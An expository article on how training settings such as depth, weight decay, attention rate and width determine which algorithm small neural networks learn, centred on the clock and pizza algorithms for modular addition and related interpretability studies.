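# Training conditions that determine which algorithm a neural network learns

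## What it means for training conditions to select an algorithm

A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, and training automatically sets those numbers from examples. Nobody specifies how the trained network gets from a question to its answer. Two networks can therefore learn the same task from the same examples, answer every test question correctly, and still compute their answers differently. The difference matters when the networks receive inputs unlike those in training, because two methods that agree on familiar inputs may each fail on different new ones.

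In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced such a population by training 270 small networks to label strings of parentheses true or false. Each true string in the training data was properly nested, like (()()), and each false string had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could score perfectly by checking the nesting or just by counting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of this kind. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings such as )(, which have equal counts but bad nesting. One group of networks accepted nearly all of these strings, as a counting rule would, and another group rejected most of them. A small remainder judged them by the first symbol alone, a shortcut that cannot explain those networks' near-perfect scores on the familiar strings.

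A trained network's learned algorithm is the sequence of internal computations by which it turns inputs into outputs. A training condition is anything an experimenter can set before or during training. Li and colleagues varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads, the strength of weight decay and the random numbers used in training. No network with a single layer learned the nesting rule, while networks with two or three layers learned either rule.

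### How training works

3Blue1Brown's online lesson *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* uses a common first example, a network that reads handwritten digits. The 784 pixels of an image enter the network as 784 numbers and pass through a series of layers, each made of simple units. A unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. With two inner layers of 16 units and ten outputs, one for each digit, this network has 13,002 adjustable numbers. These are the weights and the added constants, though "the weights" usually means both. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers.

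Training starts from random weights, called the initialization, whose scale is the typical size of those weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent computes which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats. The learning rate sets the length of the step, and the optimizer is the rule that turns the slope of the loss into a step. The usual picture is a ball rolling downhill into a valley. 3Blue1Brown points out that a landscape can have many valleys, and the one the ball stops in depends on where it started.

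The loss depends only on the network's answers, so two methods that give the same answers have the same loss. Something other than the loss must therefore select which one the network learns.

Weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero, is the easiest such influence to follow. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay*, a textbook chapter, writes one step of training as

w ← (1 − ηλ) w − η ∂L/∂w

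where w stands for the weights, L for the loss, η for the learning rate and λ for the strength of the decay. Each step first shrinks the weights by the factor 1 − ηλ and then follows the slope of the loss. The same chapter has an example with two thermometers side by side, whose readings differ only by a tiny error. Suppose that a model should output twice the temperature. Weights of 1 and 1 achieve this, and so do weights of 501 and −499, because the two readings nearly cancel. If the tiny difference between the thermometers happens to match noise in the training data, training without decay prefers the second pair, which then fails badly on new readings. The squares of the weights sum to 2 in the first case and to 500,002 in the second, so even slight weight decay reverses the preference.

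Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of symbols and keeps a list of numbers for each position. The length of that list is the transformer's width. An attention head moves information to each position from other positions, in proportions the network computes from their contents. Ordinary layers then process each position separately.

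The seed is the number the computer uses to generate the random starting weights and the random order of the training examples. Two networks whose training differs only in the seed can learn different algorithms, so one run is weak evidence about a training condition. Li and colleagues trained 15 networks for each of their 18 combinations of settings, pairing each of five seeds for the weights with each of three for the data order. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks with the same task and loss developed different internal structures depending on initialization, and warns against drawing conclusions from a single run.

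Engineers call many of these settings hyperparameters. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) defines hyperparameters as the parameters, other than weights and biases, that specify a network and its learning process. "Training condition" is a broader term because it also covers the amount and variety of the data.

### Two small test tasks

Addition modulo p is ordinary addition on a circle of p numbers. On a clock face p is 12, and 8 + 6 = 2. With p = 59, a common choice, the full addition table has 3,481 entries. The network sees part of the table and has to fill in the rest, which *Grokking* (Power, Burda et al., 2022) compares to solving a Sudoku. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 7 comes after 6, so any circular arrangement of the numbers inside the network is learned. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al.,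 2023) found that some networks add angles, as the hand of a clock does, while others use a different geometric method and are also perfectly accurate.

Power and colleagues first reported grokking on tables of this kind. In grokking, a network starts to perform well on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data. In one run on division modulo 97, training accuracy was near perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the unseen entries took close to 1,000,000 steps to reach that level.

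The other main task is prediction from examples in the prompt. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) gave a transformer up to 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight weights form a hidden vector, which stays the same within a prompt and changes between prompts. The network has to predict each y from the pairs before it. The network's own weights stay fixed as it does this, which distinguishes in-context learning from training. During training, the hidden vectors come from a finite list of M vectors, and M is the task diversity.

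A network can do well here in two ways. The memorizing predictor averages the M listed vectors, weighting each by how well it fits the pairs so far. This is the best possible method when the hidden vector is on the list. The generalizing predictor uses ridge regression, a least-squares fit with the same penalty on large weights as weight decay. It is the best possible method when the hidden vector is a new draw from the bell-shaped distribution that produced the list. Raventós and colleagues found that their networks changed from the memorizing predictor to the generalizing one as M rose past a threshold.

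Researchers use small tasks because they can write down the candidate algorithms exactly and calculate what each would answer. Nobody can do that for a model trained on text from the internet, where even the list of tasks is vague. Small networks also train quickly, so one group can do hundreds of runs. But results on toy problems may not carry over to anything larger. Physicists take the same risk with the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, defends the model by appeal to universality, meaning that many different physical systems share the same qualitative behaviour near a phase transition. That defence rests on a long record in physics, and researchers would need to establish a similar record for neural networks.

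### Phase diagrams, order parameters and sharp transitions

The vocabulary for these results also comes from physics. A phase diagram of water has temperature and pressure as its axes, and its regions show where water is ice, liquid or vapour. In a phase diagram of learned algorithms, the axes are training conditions, such as width or the number of tasks, and the regions show which algorithm a network learns. Training time can be an axis too, since a network may pass through several algorithms during training.

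To draw the map, an experimenter needs an order parameter, a measured number that shows which phase a system is in. For a magnet, it is the magnetization, the degree to which the atomic spins line up. For the parentheses networks, it could be the share of badly nested strings that a network rejects, which is near 0 if the network counts parentheses and high if it checks nesting.

"Phase diagram" also has a second use, which is easy to confuse with this one. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, plot two measured properties of a model's internal representations, roughly how well they separate one document from another and in how many directions they vary within a document. A position on this diagram describes the network's internal state but doesn't show which settings produced it.

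Kadanoff classifies transitions between regions as first-order, where the order parameter jumps, or continuous, where the size of the jump has shrunk to zero. Strictly, neither can happen in a finite system. The free energy, which determines the other thermodynamic quantities, comes from the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, one for each configuration. When the sum is finite, it is positive and smooth, so its logarithm is also smooth and nothing can jump. In a small magnet, the magnetization passes gradually through zero as the external field reverses. Adding more sites makes the slope steeper, but it becomes a true jump only in the infinite limit. Measurements may not reveal this smoothness because, as *Less is Different* (2011) notes, a finite system behaves like an infinite one until it comes very close to the transition.

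The proof for magnets in thermal equilibrium does not carry over to neural networks, but the practical test still applies. It is to increase some quantity and see whether the change gets steeper. A change that becomes abrupt in a stated limit is a sharp transition, while one that stays gradual is a crossover. Raventós and colleagues make a claim of the first kind when they argue that their threshold sharpens as the number of examples per task grows. Usage elsewhere is looser. Zhong and colleagues, for example, describe both "sharp algorithmic phase transitions" and a continuous change, with possible hybrid networks in between.

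A gradual curve can arise because each network near the boundary blends two algorithms, or because each network uses only one and the proportion of runs using each algorithm shifts. The average over seeds looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining individual runs. The parentheses networks fell into distinct clusters, which favours the second explanation in that experiment.

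### Evidence from outputs and from inside

There are two ways to find out which algorithm a network has learned, and both can mislead. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, used both on the same networks. The task was to continue sequences from Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. They first defined four ideal predictors, two that memorize the training chains and two that generalize to new ones. One predictor of each kind uses the frequencies of single states, and the other uses the frequencies of neighbouring pairs of states. They then measured how far the network's predictions were from those of each ideal predictor.

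This evidence is behavioural, so its strength depends on the inputs and the formulas. On familiar strings, no test of outputs could have distinguished the counting networks from the nesting ones. Different formulas can also make nearly the same predictions. When the number of training chains was large, two of the four predictors treated all next states as almost equally likely, so a network that resembled one resembled the other. Even a perfect match with a formula does not identify the mechanism. Gibson and colleagues show that transformers could in principle reach optimal generalization through two distinct circuits, a circuit being the part of a network that carries out a given computation.

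For evidence from inside the network, they measured where the attention heads looked, for instance how much the first layer attended to the immediately preceding state. Used as order parameters, these measurements reproduced the map obtained from the outputs. To trace the circuits, they then replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average value and recorded how much the predictions changed.

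Internal evidence can also be ambiguous, because several explanations can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two inner layers of three units each to compute "exactly one of these two inputs is true". The network was small enough to check every possible circuit. Many circuits reproduced its behaviour without error, a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways, and two different candidate algorithms both passed a strict causal test. Li and colleagues found a related problem with attention patterns. Patterns that tracked nesting predicted which networks would follow the nesting rule, but when the researchers disabled the heads responsible, some of those heads turned out to have been working against the rule.

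Agreement between the two kinds of evidence is therefore worth much more than either alone. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes comparing families of circuits because comparisons between single circuits are ill-defined. An algorithm class is similarly a family of learned algorithms that share one scheme but differ in details. For example, two networks might both add angles on a circle but space the numbers differently around it.

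### Whether the selection is regular

Multiple realizability is the possibility that different mechanisms perform the same function. *Multiple Realizability* (Polger, 2024) gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures, the mushroom bodies, in bees. Philosophers have long argued over whether, in such cases, a science of the function can be reduced to a science of the mechanisms.

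Researchers can vary the mechanisms of trained networks at will, so they can test experimentally whether training conditions select among those mechanisms in a regular way. Selection would be regular if the same conditions led to the same algorithm class, or to the same proportions of classes, across seeds, and if a boundary found on one task helped to predict the boundary on another. Such regularity is not guaranteed. In the parentheses experiment, adding weight decay pushed networks with one or three layers towards counting and networks with two layers towards nesting. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the other settings, so a law about weight decay would also have to mention depth.

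## Clock and pizza, and the effect of attention strength and width

Modular addition gives a closer view of selection than the parentheses task, because both rival algorithms fit into short formulas that researchers can compare with the numbers inside a trained network. The algorithms begin in the same way. The network stores a list of numbers for each symbol, the symbol's embedding, and training arranges the embeddings so that in some plane they lie on a circle. The number a sits at the point

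E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

Here w is an angle, not a weight. The frequency k is the whole number of times that the numbers 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. On a clock face p is 12 and k is 1, so neighbouring numbers are 30° apart. Both algorithms also end by giving every possible answer c a score, called a logit, and the network's answer is the c with the highest logit.

### The clock

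The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. For 8 + 6 on a clock face, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The sum is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2.

A network holds coordinates instead of angles, so it has to use the angle-addition formulas from trigonometry:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Every term on the right multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b. To score a candidate c, the network then multiplies the two results by the fixed numbers cos wc and sin wc and adds:

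logit(c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc = cos w(a+b−c)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo p.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer of width 128 trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. They called it Fourier multiplication, and the name "clock" came later. Their network ran it on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the logits. A single frequency would always rank the right answer first, but by a tiny margin. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998 against 1 for the right one. With k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves easily separates the right answer from the wrong one. Networks trained with other seeds used other frequencies.

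The hard step is the multiplication. An ordinary layer can only approximate a product, but an attention head multiplies by design, because its proportions themselves depend on the inputs. In this network, the share of attention that a head paid to a was close to

0.5 + g(cos wa − cos wb) + h(sin wa − sin wb)

with constants g and h and a single frequency for each head. The formula accounted for about 98% or more of the variation in every head. When a head applies this share to vectors that are also waves in a and b, products such as cos wa · sin wb appear. Two of the four heads worked in this way, while the other two mainly amplified the embeddings.

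Nanda and colleagues then tested this account. A weighted sum of the five waves cos w(a+b−c) explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the real logits with this sum reduced the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the logits that the sum left out was slightly hurting performance. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss a lot, and deleting all the other frequencies lowered it. They found variants of the same algorithm with four more seeds, with other primes, with two layers and with larger shares of the table. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still uses the clock as the standard description of this network, though it takes it from the earlier papers.

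They used the same formulas to track how the algorithm formed during training, removing its frequencies at each stage and measuring how much worse the network performed. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it learned the clock algorithm while its loss on unseen pairs stayed high. That loss dropped only afterward, as weight decay removed the memorized answers. The algorithm had therefore formed gradually, even though grokking looked sudden from the loss on unseen pairs.

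### The pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers. Model A has constant attention, so its attention layer cannot multiply the two embeddings and only adds them with fixed weights. Model B is an ordinary transformer like the one above. Model A learned a different algorithm, which works inside the circle instead of on its edge.

It starts from the midpoint of the two embedded points. The identities for cos x + cos y and sin x + sin y turn this midpoint into

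(E(a) + E(b))/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The bracket on the right is a direction, at half the angle the clock would compute. The factor in front sets the midpoint's distance from the centre, and a negative factor puts the midpoint on the opposite side. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. Each answer has a pair of facing slices around its line, which is why the algorithm is called the pizza. The network has to double the midpoint's angle, which also merges the two facing slices, since twice 180° is a full turn.

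For 8 + 6, the two points are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). Their midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies at 210°, 0.87 from the centre. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, so the answer is again 2. The sum 1 + 1 has the same answer, but its midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre, at 30°.

Doubling an angle exactly would again need multiplication, but absolute values come close. They are easy for these networks, whose units use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The sum ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is exactly |x|. Write (x, y) for the midpoint, t for the half-angle w(a+b)/2 and D for the distance |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. Then

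|x| − |y| = D(|cos t| − |sin t|) ≈ D cos 2t = D cos w(a+b)

The approximation works because |cos t| − |sin t| repeats every 180°, as cos 2t does, and the two agree at every multiple of 45°. Between those angles they differ by at most 0.17. Turning the axes by 45° gives the other coordinate in the same way:

(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ D sin w(a+b)

In the example these two expressions come to 0.32 and 0.61, a direction of about 63°. This is slightly off, but still far closer to 2 than to any other hour. Scoring the candidates as before gives

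logit(c) ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

The pizza differs from the clock only in the extra factor in front, which is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. This factor doesn't depend on the details of the circuit. Zhong and colleagues prove that any combination of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb that treats a and b alike contains cos(w(a−b)/2). They therefore define the pizza by its pattern of logits and let the circuit vary.

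Real circuits vary. In one attention-free network whose weights have been traced, 44 units served a single circle and together approximated a cosine of the doubled angle. The evidence for the transformers is thinner. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by running every possible input through the layer, which shows what the layer computes but not how.

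Unlike the clock, the pizza fails when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle, because the extra factor is then zero and every candidate gets the same score. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a clock face, where 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although the right answers are 8 and 10. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but with p = 59 the factor still falls to about 0.027 for the worst pairs.

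Using several circles fixes this, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another. The three main circles in Model A had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the factor is 0.027 on the first circle, 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third, so the second and third circles determine the answer.

Model A also had three companion circles, each with twice the frequency of a main one. Points opposite each other on a main circle coincide on its companion. The companion adds −cos w(a−b) · cos w(a+b−c) to the logit, which supports the right answer most strongly for these opposite pairs, the ones the main circle cannot handle. By the end of training, removing the companions reduced accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%.

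### Measuring which algorithm a network uses

Zhong and colleagues sorted many networks automatically using two order parameters based on the differences between the formulas. They trained all their networks on addition modulo 59, with 80% of the table as training data.

Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the two input embeddings (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles), averaged over 100 random choices of a, b and c. A pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so its two gradients are identical and the similarity is 1. For the clock formula, the similarity is cos w(a−b), which averages to zero over all pairs. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B scored 33.36%, so by this measure Model B is clearly not a pizza, though it doesn't fully match the clock formula either.

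Distance irrelevance looks at the logit of the correct answer, where the clock formula gives 1 and the pizza formula gives the extra factor alone. It is the ratio

q = (average spread of correct logits among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread of correct logits over all pairs)

with spread measured by the standard deviation. If the correct logit depends only on the difference between the two numbers, q is 0. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues describe values up to 0.4 as typical of pizzas and higher ones as typical of clocks. The measure is less natural for clocks, because a perfect clock would give every correct answer the same logit and leave q as zero divided by zero. What it picks up in a real clock network is leftover variation. In Model B some of that variation followed a + b, which neither formula predicts, and the researchers could only guess that the final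 scoring step was imperfect.

For a more direct view, they used circle isolation, which deletes everything from the embeddings except the planes of one or a few circles. With one circle, Model A kept 32.8% accuracy and failed completely at particular values of a − b, as expected from the extra factor. With the three largest planes, it reached 91.4%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 99.7% for the three main circles and does not explain the difference.) Model B reached 100% with three planes, and its accuracy did not depend on a − b.

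For each isolated circle of Model A, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in all the logits and the clock formula about 75%. The two formulas share the factor cos w(a+b−c), so the clock formula would explain about 80% even for a perfect pizza, and the 75% is not evidence for a partial clock. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues obtained with the clock formula is therefore too high for a pure pizza.

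The paper's section on phase transitions opens by mistakenly calling Model A the clock and Model B the pizza. According to the measurements and the rest of the text, Model A is the pizza and Model B is the clock. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reanalyses Model A and also treats it as the pizza.

### The map of attention rate and width

Models A and B are the two ends of a scale. For the networks in between, Zhong and colleagues replaced each matrix M of learned attention weights by

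M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a matrix of ones and α is the attention rate. At α = 0 attention is constant and at α = 1 it is fully learned. They trained one set of one-layer networks at width 128, and another at widths from 32 to 512, drawing the attention rate at random between 0 and 1 for each run.

The circular networks learned the pizza algorithm at low attention rates and the clock algorithm at high ones. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the clock algorithm. The researchers describe the boundary as almost linear in attention rate and width. However, they drew it with logistic regression, which in its usual form fits a straight line whatever the shape of the data, so the line is weak evidence that the boundary is straight. The researchers also chose the cut-offs. For distance irrelevance they used 0.6, although they give 0.4 as the usual upper end for pizzas.

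"The Clock and the Pizza" attributes the choice of algorithm to which part of the network is more prominent. Attention supplies the multiplication that a clock needs, and the ordinary layers supply the absolute values that a pizza needs. Raising the attention rate makes attention more prominent. Widening the network makes the ordinary layers more prominent, because their outputs become longer vectors while each attention weight remains a single number.

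The finding about attention is well supported because the experimenters chose the attention rate at random. However, lowering the rate also increases the total attention weight, by up to a factor of two, because learned attention weights add up to 1 over the two positions, whereas the matrix of ones gives each position a weight of 1.

The part of the explanation about width is much less secure. In these networks, width sets the size of the embeddings, each attention head and the ordinary layer all at once, while the number of heads stays at four. Zhong and colleagues did not test the explanation by changing only the number of heads or only the number of units in the ordinary layer. They did extrapolate the boundary to width 1,024, which suggested that pizzas might appear there even with full attention. "After several tries" they found one, with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance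 irrelevance of 0.156. They do not report how many tries it took or what the other runs learned, so the result shows that such a pizza can occur but gives little indication of how often.

If this explanation is right, networks without attention should all tend to learn the pizza algorithm. Most of the designs that added the two embeddings did, and those with an extra layer were more pizza-like than the simplest one. But a design that placed the two embeddings side by side usually had very high distance irrelevance and was more often non-circular. So removing attention is not enough to produce the pizza algorithm, and how a network combines its inputs also matters.

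Replacing ReLU with a smoother function, using separate embeddings for the two positions, and adding an equals sign after the inputs all left the map in place. These runs show that the pattern is robust, but they don't test its proposed cause. In one run with full attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early and then gradually disappeared. This would fit a competition in which attention prevails only later in training, though a single run can't establish it.

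Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, cast doubt on the role of attention itself. They report that it acts only as a weak nonlinearity. In their fully attentive networks, most units in the next layer received a wave in a plus a wave in b, and only a few also received the kind of term that comes from multiplying the two. When they computed both order parameters over all combinations of a, b and c instead of a sample of 100, the results for networks with constant attention and networks with learned attention overlapped substantially. Gradient symmetricity separated the two types better than distance irrelevance did, but neither always succeeded. They argue that both types use the same algorithm. However, this is not a direct replication of the map, because they trained on 90% of the table and used learning rates and weight decay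 that differed from those of Zhong and colleagues and also between the two types of network.

### What the map leaves out

The map covers only networks with perfect accuracy on unseen pairs and nearly perfect circles in their embeddings. Zhong and colleagues measured circularity by how closely the four main directions of variation in the embeddings match pure waves, and kept networks that scored at least 99.5%. Among networks with perfect accuracy, only 34.31% of those with one layer met this threshold, as did 9.95% of those with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four.

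The rest arranged the numbers along lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and nobody worked out their algorithms in that study. The threshold for circularity is strict, so some of them may use something close to the clock or pizza algorithm. Non-circular networks also appeared at low attention rates, so the filter may remove more runs from one side of the map than from the other. Plots of the same two order parameters are noisier when these networks are included. The map therefore shows which of two algorithms a network learns if it learns a clean circle, which most runs did not.

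Even among the circular networks, some fall between the two types. Zhong and colleagues propose hybrids in which some circles would work as clocks and others as pizzas. A network could easily combine the two, since it only adds up the logits from each circle. Training many seeds at one setting near the boundary would help show how common such hybrids are, but each run in the sweep drew its own attention rate.

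## Whether clock and pizza are two algorithms or one

If a network can freely add clocks and pizzas together, the two may be variants of a single method. Two 2025 papers, by overlapping groups of researchers, argue that they are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes a general scheme that includes both. In the second paper, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare the internal geometry of networks with constant and learned attention and report that it is nearly the same.

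### The approximate Chinese remainder theorem

The Chinese remainder theorem breaks a sum on a large circle into sums on smaller ones. A clock face has 12 hours, and 12 is 3 × 4. Since 3 and 4 have no common factor, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 together identify each hour. The sum 8 + 6 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, so the answer is 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder.

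A wave can pick out a coset. On the clock face, a wave of frequency 4 repeats every three numbers, so it has the same height at 2, 5, 8 and 11. When p is a prime such as 59, no wave repeats exactly before going all the way round, but many nearly do. A wave of frequency 15 repeats about every 3.93 numbers. If it peaks at 2 with height 1, its height is still 0.994 at 6 and 57, and 0.977 at 10 and 53. In the first paper, McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers like this an approximate coset.

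Model A, the pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analysed, has a wave of this kind. Its main frequencies are 44, 17 and 3, and frequency 44 traces the same circle as frequency 15 in the opposite direction. If the right answer is 2, the five candidates with the highest scores on each circle are:

- frequency 44: 2, 6, 57, 10, 53
- frequency 17: 2, 9, 54, 16, 47
- frequency 3: 2, 22, 41, 42, 21

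Only 2 is on all three lists. The network adds scores instead of comparing lists, but the effect is similar, because a candidate needs high scores on every circle to get the highest total. McCracken and colleagues call this scheme the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem and argue that all the networks they studied use it.

Their claim rests on a formula for single units, the simple neuron model. A simple neuron of frequency k receives

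cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

and adds to the logit of each candidate c in proportion to cos(wc + φ + ψ). The phases φ and ψ set where each wave peaks. To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to the units of trained networks and replaced the units' real inputs with the fitted waves. Networks without attention kept 100% accuracy across much of a large grid of learning rates and weight decays, with one to four layers and ten seeds at each setting. Transformers did too, although their later layers also needed waves in a + b.

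This is good evidence that the units have sinusoidal responses, but weaker evidence that clock and pizza are one algorithm, because the definition of an approximate coset is so broad that, as the paper acknowledges, any unit with a sinusoidal response satisfies it. Both algorithms use several circles, so both were bound to meet the definition. McCracken and colleagues also allow for different circuits, comparing their scheme to a standard search procedure that one programmer implements with a linked list and another with a queue.

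They had first expected networks to learn the exact theorem wherever p has suitable factors. Networks did favour frequencies that give exact cosets when p = 66, but they showed no such preference across 100,000 seeds when p = 91, which is 7 × 13.

### How many frequencies a network uses

The right answer scores 1 on every circle, so m circles give it a total of m. A wrong answer may come close to 1 on one circle by chance, but the probability that it does so on nearly all of them shrinks exponentially as m grows. There are only p − 1 wrong answers to rule out, so m needs to grow only about as fast as the logarithm of p. McCracken and colleagues derive that, with randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

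m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.156, this reduces to m > ln p. For p = 113, m must exceed 4.7, which is consistent with the five frequencies Nanda and colleagues found in their network. But the match depends on ρ and δ. For p = 59, the same values require five frequencies, while ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5 require 14. The derivation is also heuristic, since it uses an approximation of the cosine that holds only near its peak. It supports logarithmic growth in m but doesn't predict a particular number.

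In trained networks, logarithmic curves closely fit the number of frequencies as p ranged from 3 to 4,999. But the learning rate, weight decay and batch size also changed with p, so the curves do not isolate the effect of p.

Architecture has a much larger effect. A one-hot network has no learned embedding, and each number enters as a list of p entries, with a 1 in its own position and 0s elsewhere. With one inner layer, such a network learns about p/2 frequencies (29 for p = 59), which is all of them, since k and p − k give the same circle. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a trainable embedding or a second inner layer reduces the number to a handful. They kept the learning rate, weight decay, width and share of the table the same, so this comparison is much better controlled than the one across values of p.

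They do not know what causes the difference. The embedding does not limit what the network can compute. Each embedding had 128 entries and there were at most 66 numbers to embed, so an embedding followed by a layer of weights could reproduce any first layer of a one-hot network. The embedding's effect must therefore arise in training. The learning rule can also matter. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that, for addition modulo 31, changing the learning rule spread the computation over more frequencies.

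The one-hot case is better understood. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) gave a full set of weights for a one-hot network with a single inner layer of units that square their input. Each unit is a simple neuron, and squaring the sum of two cosines produces their product, so the network can multiply them without attention. Gromov's solution uses every frequency. A wider network has more copies of each frequency, with different phases, which helps the unwanted terms cancel. Training with gradient descent produced nearly the same weights, even without weight decay.

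Morwani, Edelman and colleagues explain why training might favour this solution in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023). A network's margin is the smallest gap, across all inputs, between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one, after rescaling the weights to a fixed overall size. As a penalty on the size of the weights shrinks towards zero, the weights with the lowest total loss approach the largest possible margin. Morwani and colleagues prove that in every network with the largest margin, each active unit has exactly one frequency and every frequency appears in at least one unit. The proof requires a prime p, training on the full table, one inner layer of squaring units, and at least 4(p − 1) of those units.

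Each unit settles on one frequency because its contribution to the average margin is a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of the amplitudes of its waves in a, b and c. If a unit splits its weights evenly between two frequencies, each amplitude falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2.8, so the two products add up to only 71% of what a single frequency would give.

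The network as a whole uses all frequencies because an equal mixture of them gives all the wrong answers exactly the same score, which maximizes the margin. The scores of the p candidates on any circle sum to zero, so the right answer's score determines the average score of the wrong ones. The margin depends on the highest wrong score, which is lowest when all the wrong scores equal that average.

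The theorem measures the size of the weights by adding the cubes of the lengths of each unit's weight vector, whereas ordinary weight decay adds the squares. A squaring unit's output grows with the cube of its weights, so ordinary weight decay would favour a few large units over many small ones. In ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay, Morwani and colleagues found nearly pure units, with about 90% of their power in one frequency.

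Network width also matters. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that a single unit trained alone does not always settle on one frequency. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), all frequencies appeared about equally often in wide two-layer networks with 1,024 units, trained on a task equivalent to addition modulo 15.

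The theorem does not cover networks with embeddings or several layers, so the small number of frequencies these networks use doesn't contradict it. But margin maximization has not yet explained why they use so few.

### Discs and tori

The phases of the units turn out to connect the clock and pizza formulas. Suppose that a network has many squaring units of one frequency, with phases spread evenly around the circle. Carrying Gromov's calculation through for two cases gives, up to an overall scale,

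independent φ and ψ: logit(c) = cos w(a+b−c)

equal φ and ψ: logit(c) = cos²(w(a−b)/2) · cos w(a+b−c)

The first is the clock formula, and the second is the pizza formula with its extra factor squared. A network without attention can therefore produce the clock's logits.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove a geometric counterpart. They take all the first-layer units of one frequency and use the units' inputs as coordinates, so that each pair (a, b) becomes a point. If φ and ψ are equal in every unit, two coordinates are enough to describe the points:

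(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb)

This is twice the midpoint that the pizza algorithm uses, and the points fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the description needs four coordinates:

(cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb)

These points lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for a and another for b. Adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth projects the torus onto the disc. The projection loses information because it merges the opposite pairs on which a single pizza circle fails.

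The clock algorithm would produce neither shape. If attention had already added the angles, the points would lie on a circle and depend only on a + b, but a wave in a plus a wave in b cannot depend only on a + b. The theorem therefore rules out the original clock wherever the simple neuron model holds. It also classifies even a slight departure from equal phases as a torus, so for real networks the useful question is how flat the shape is.

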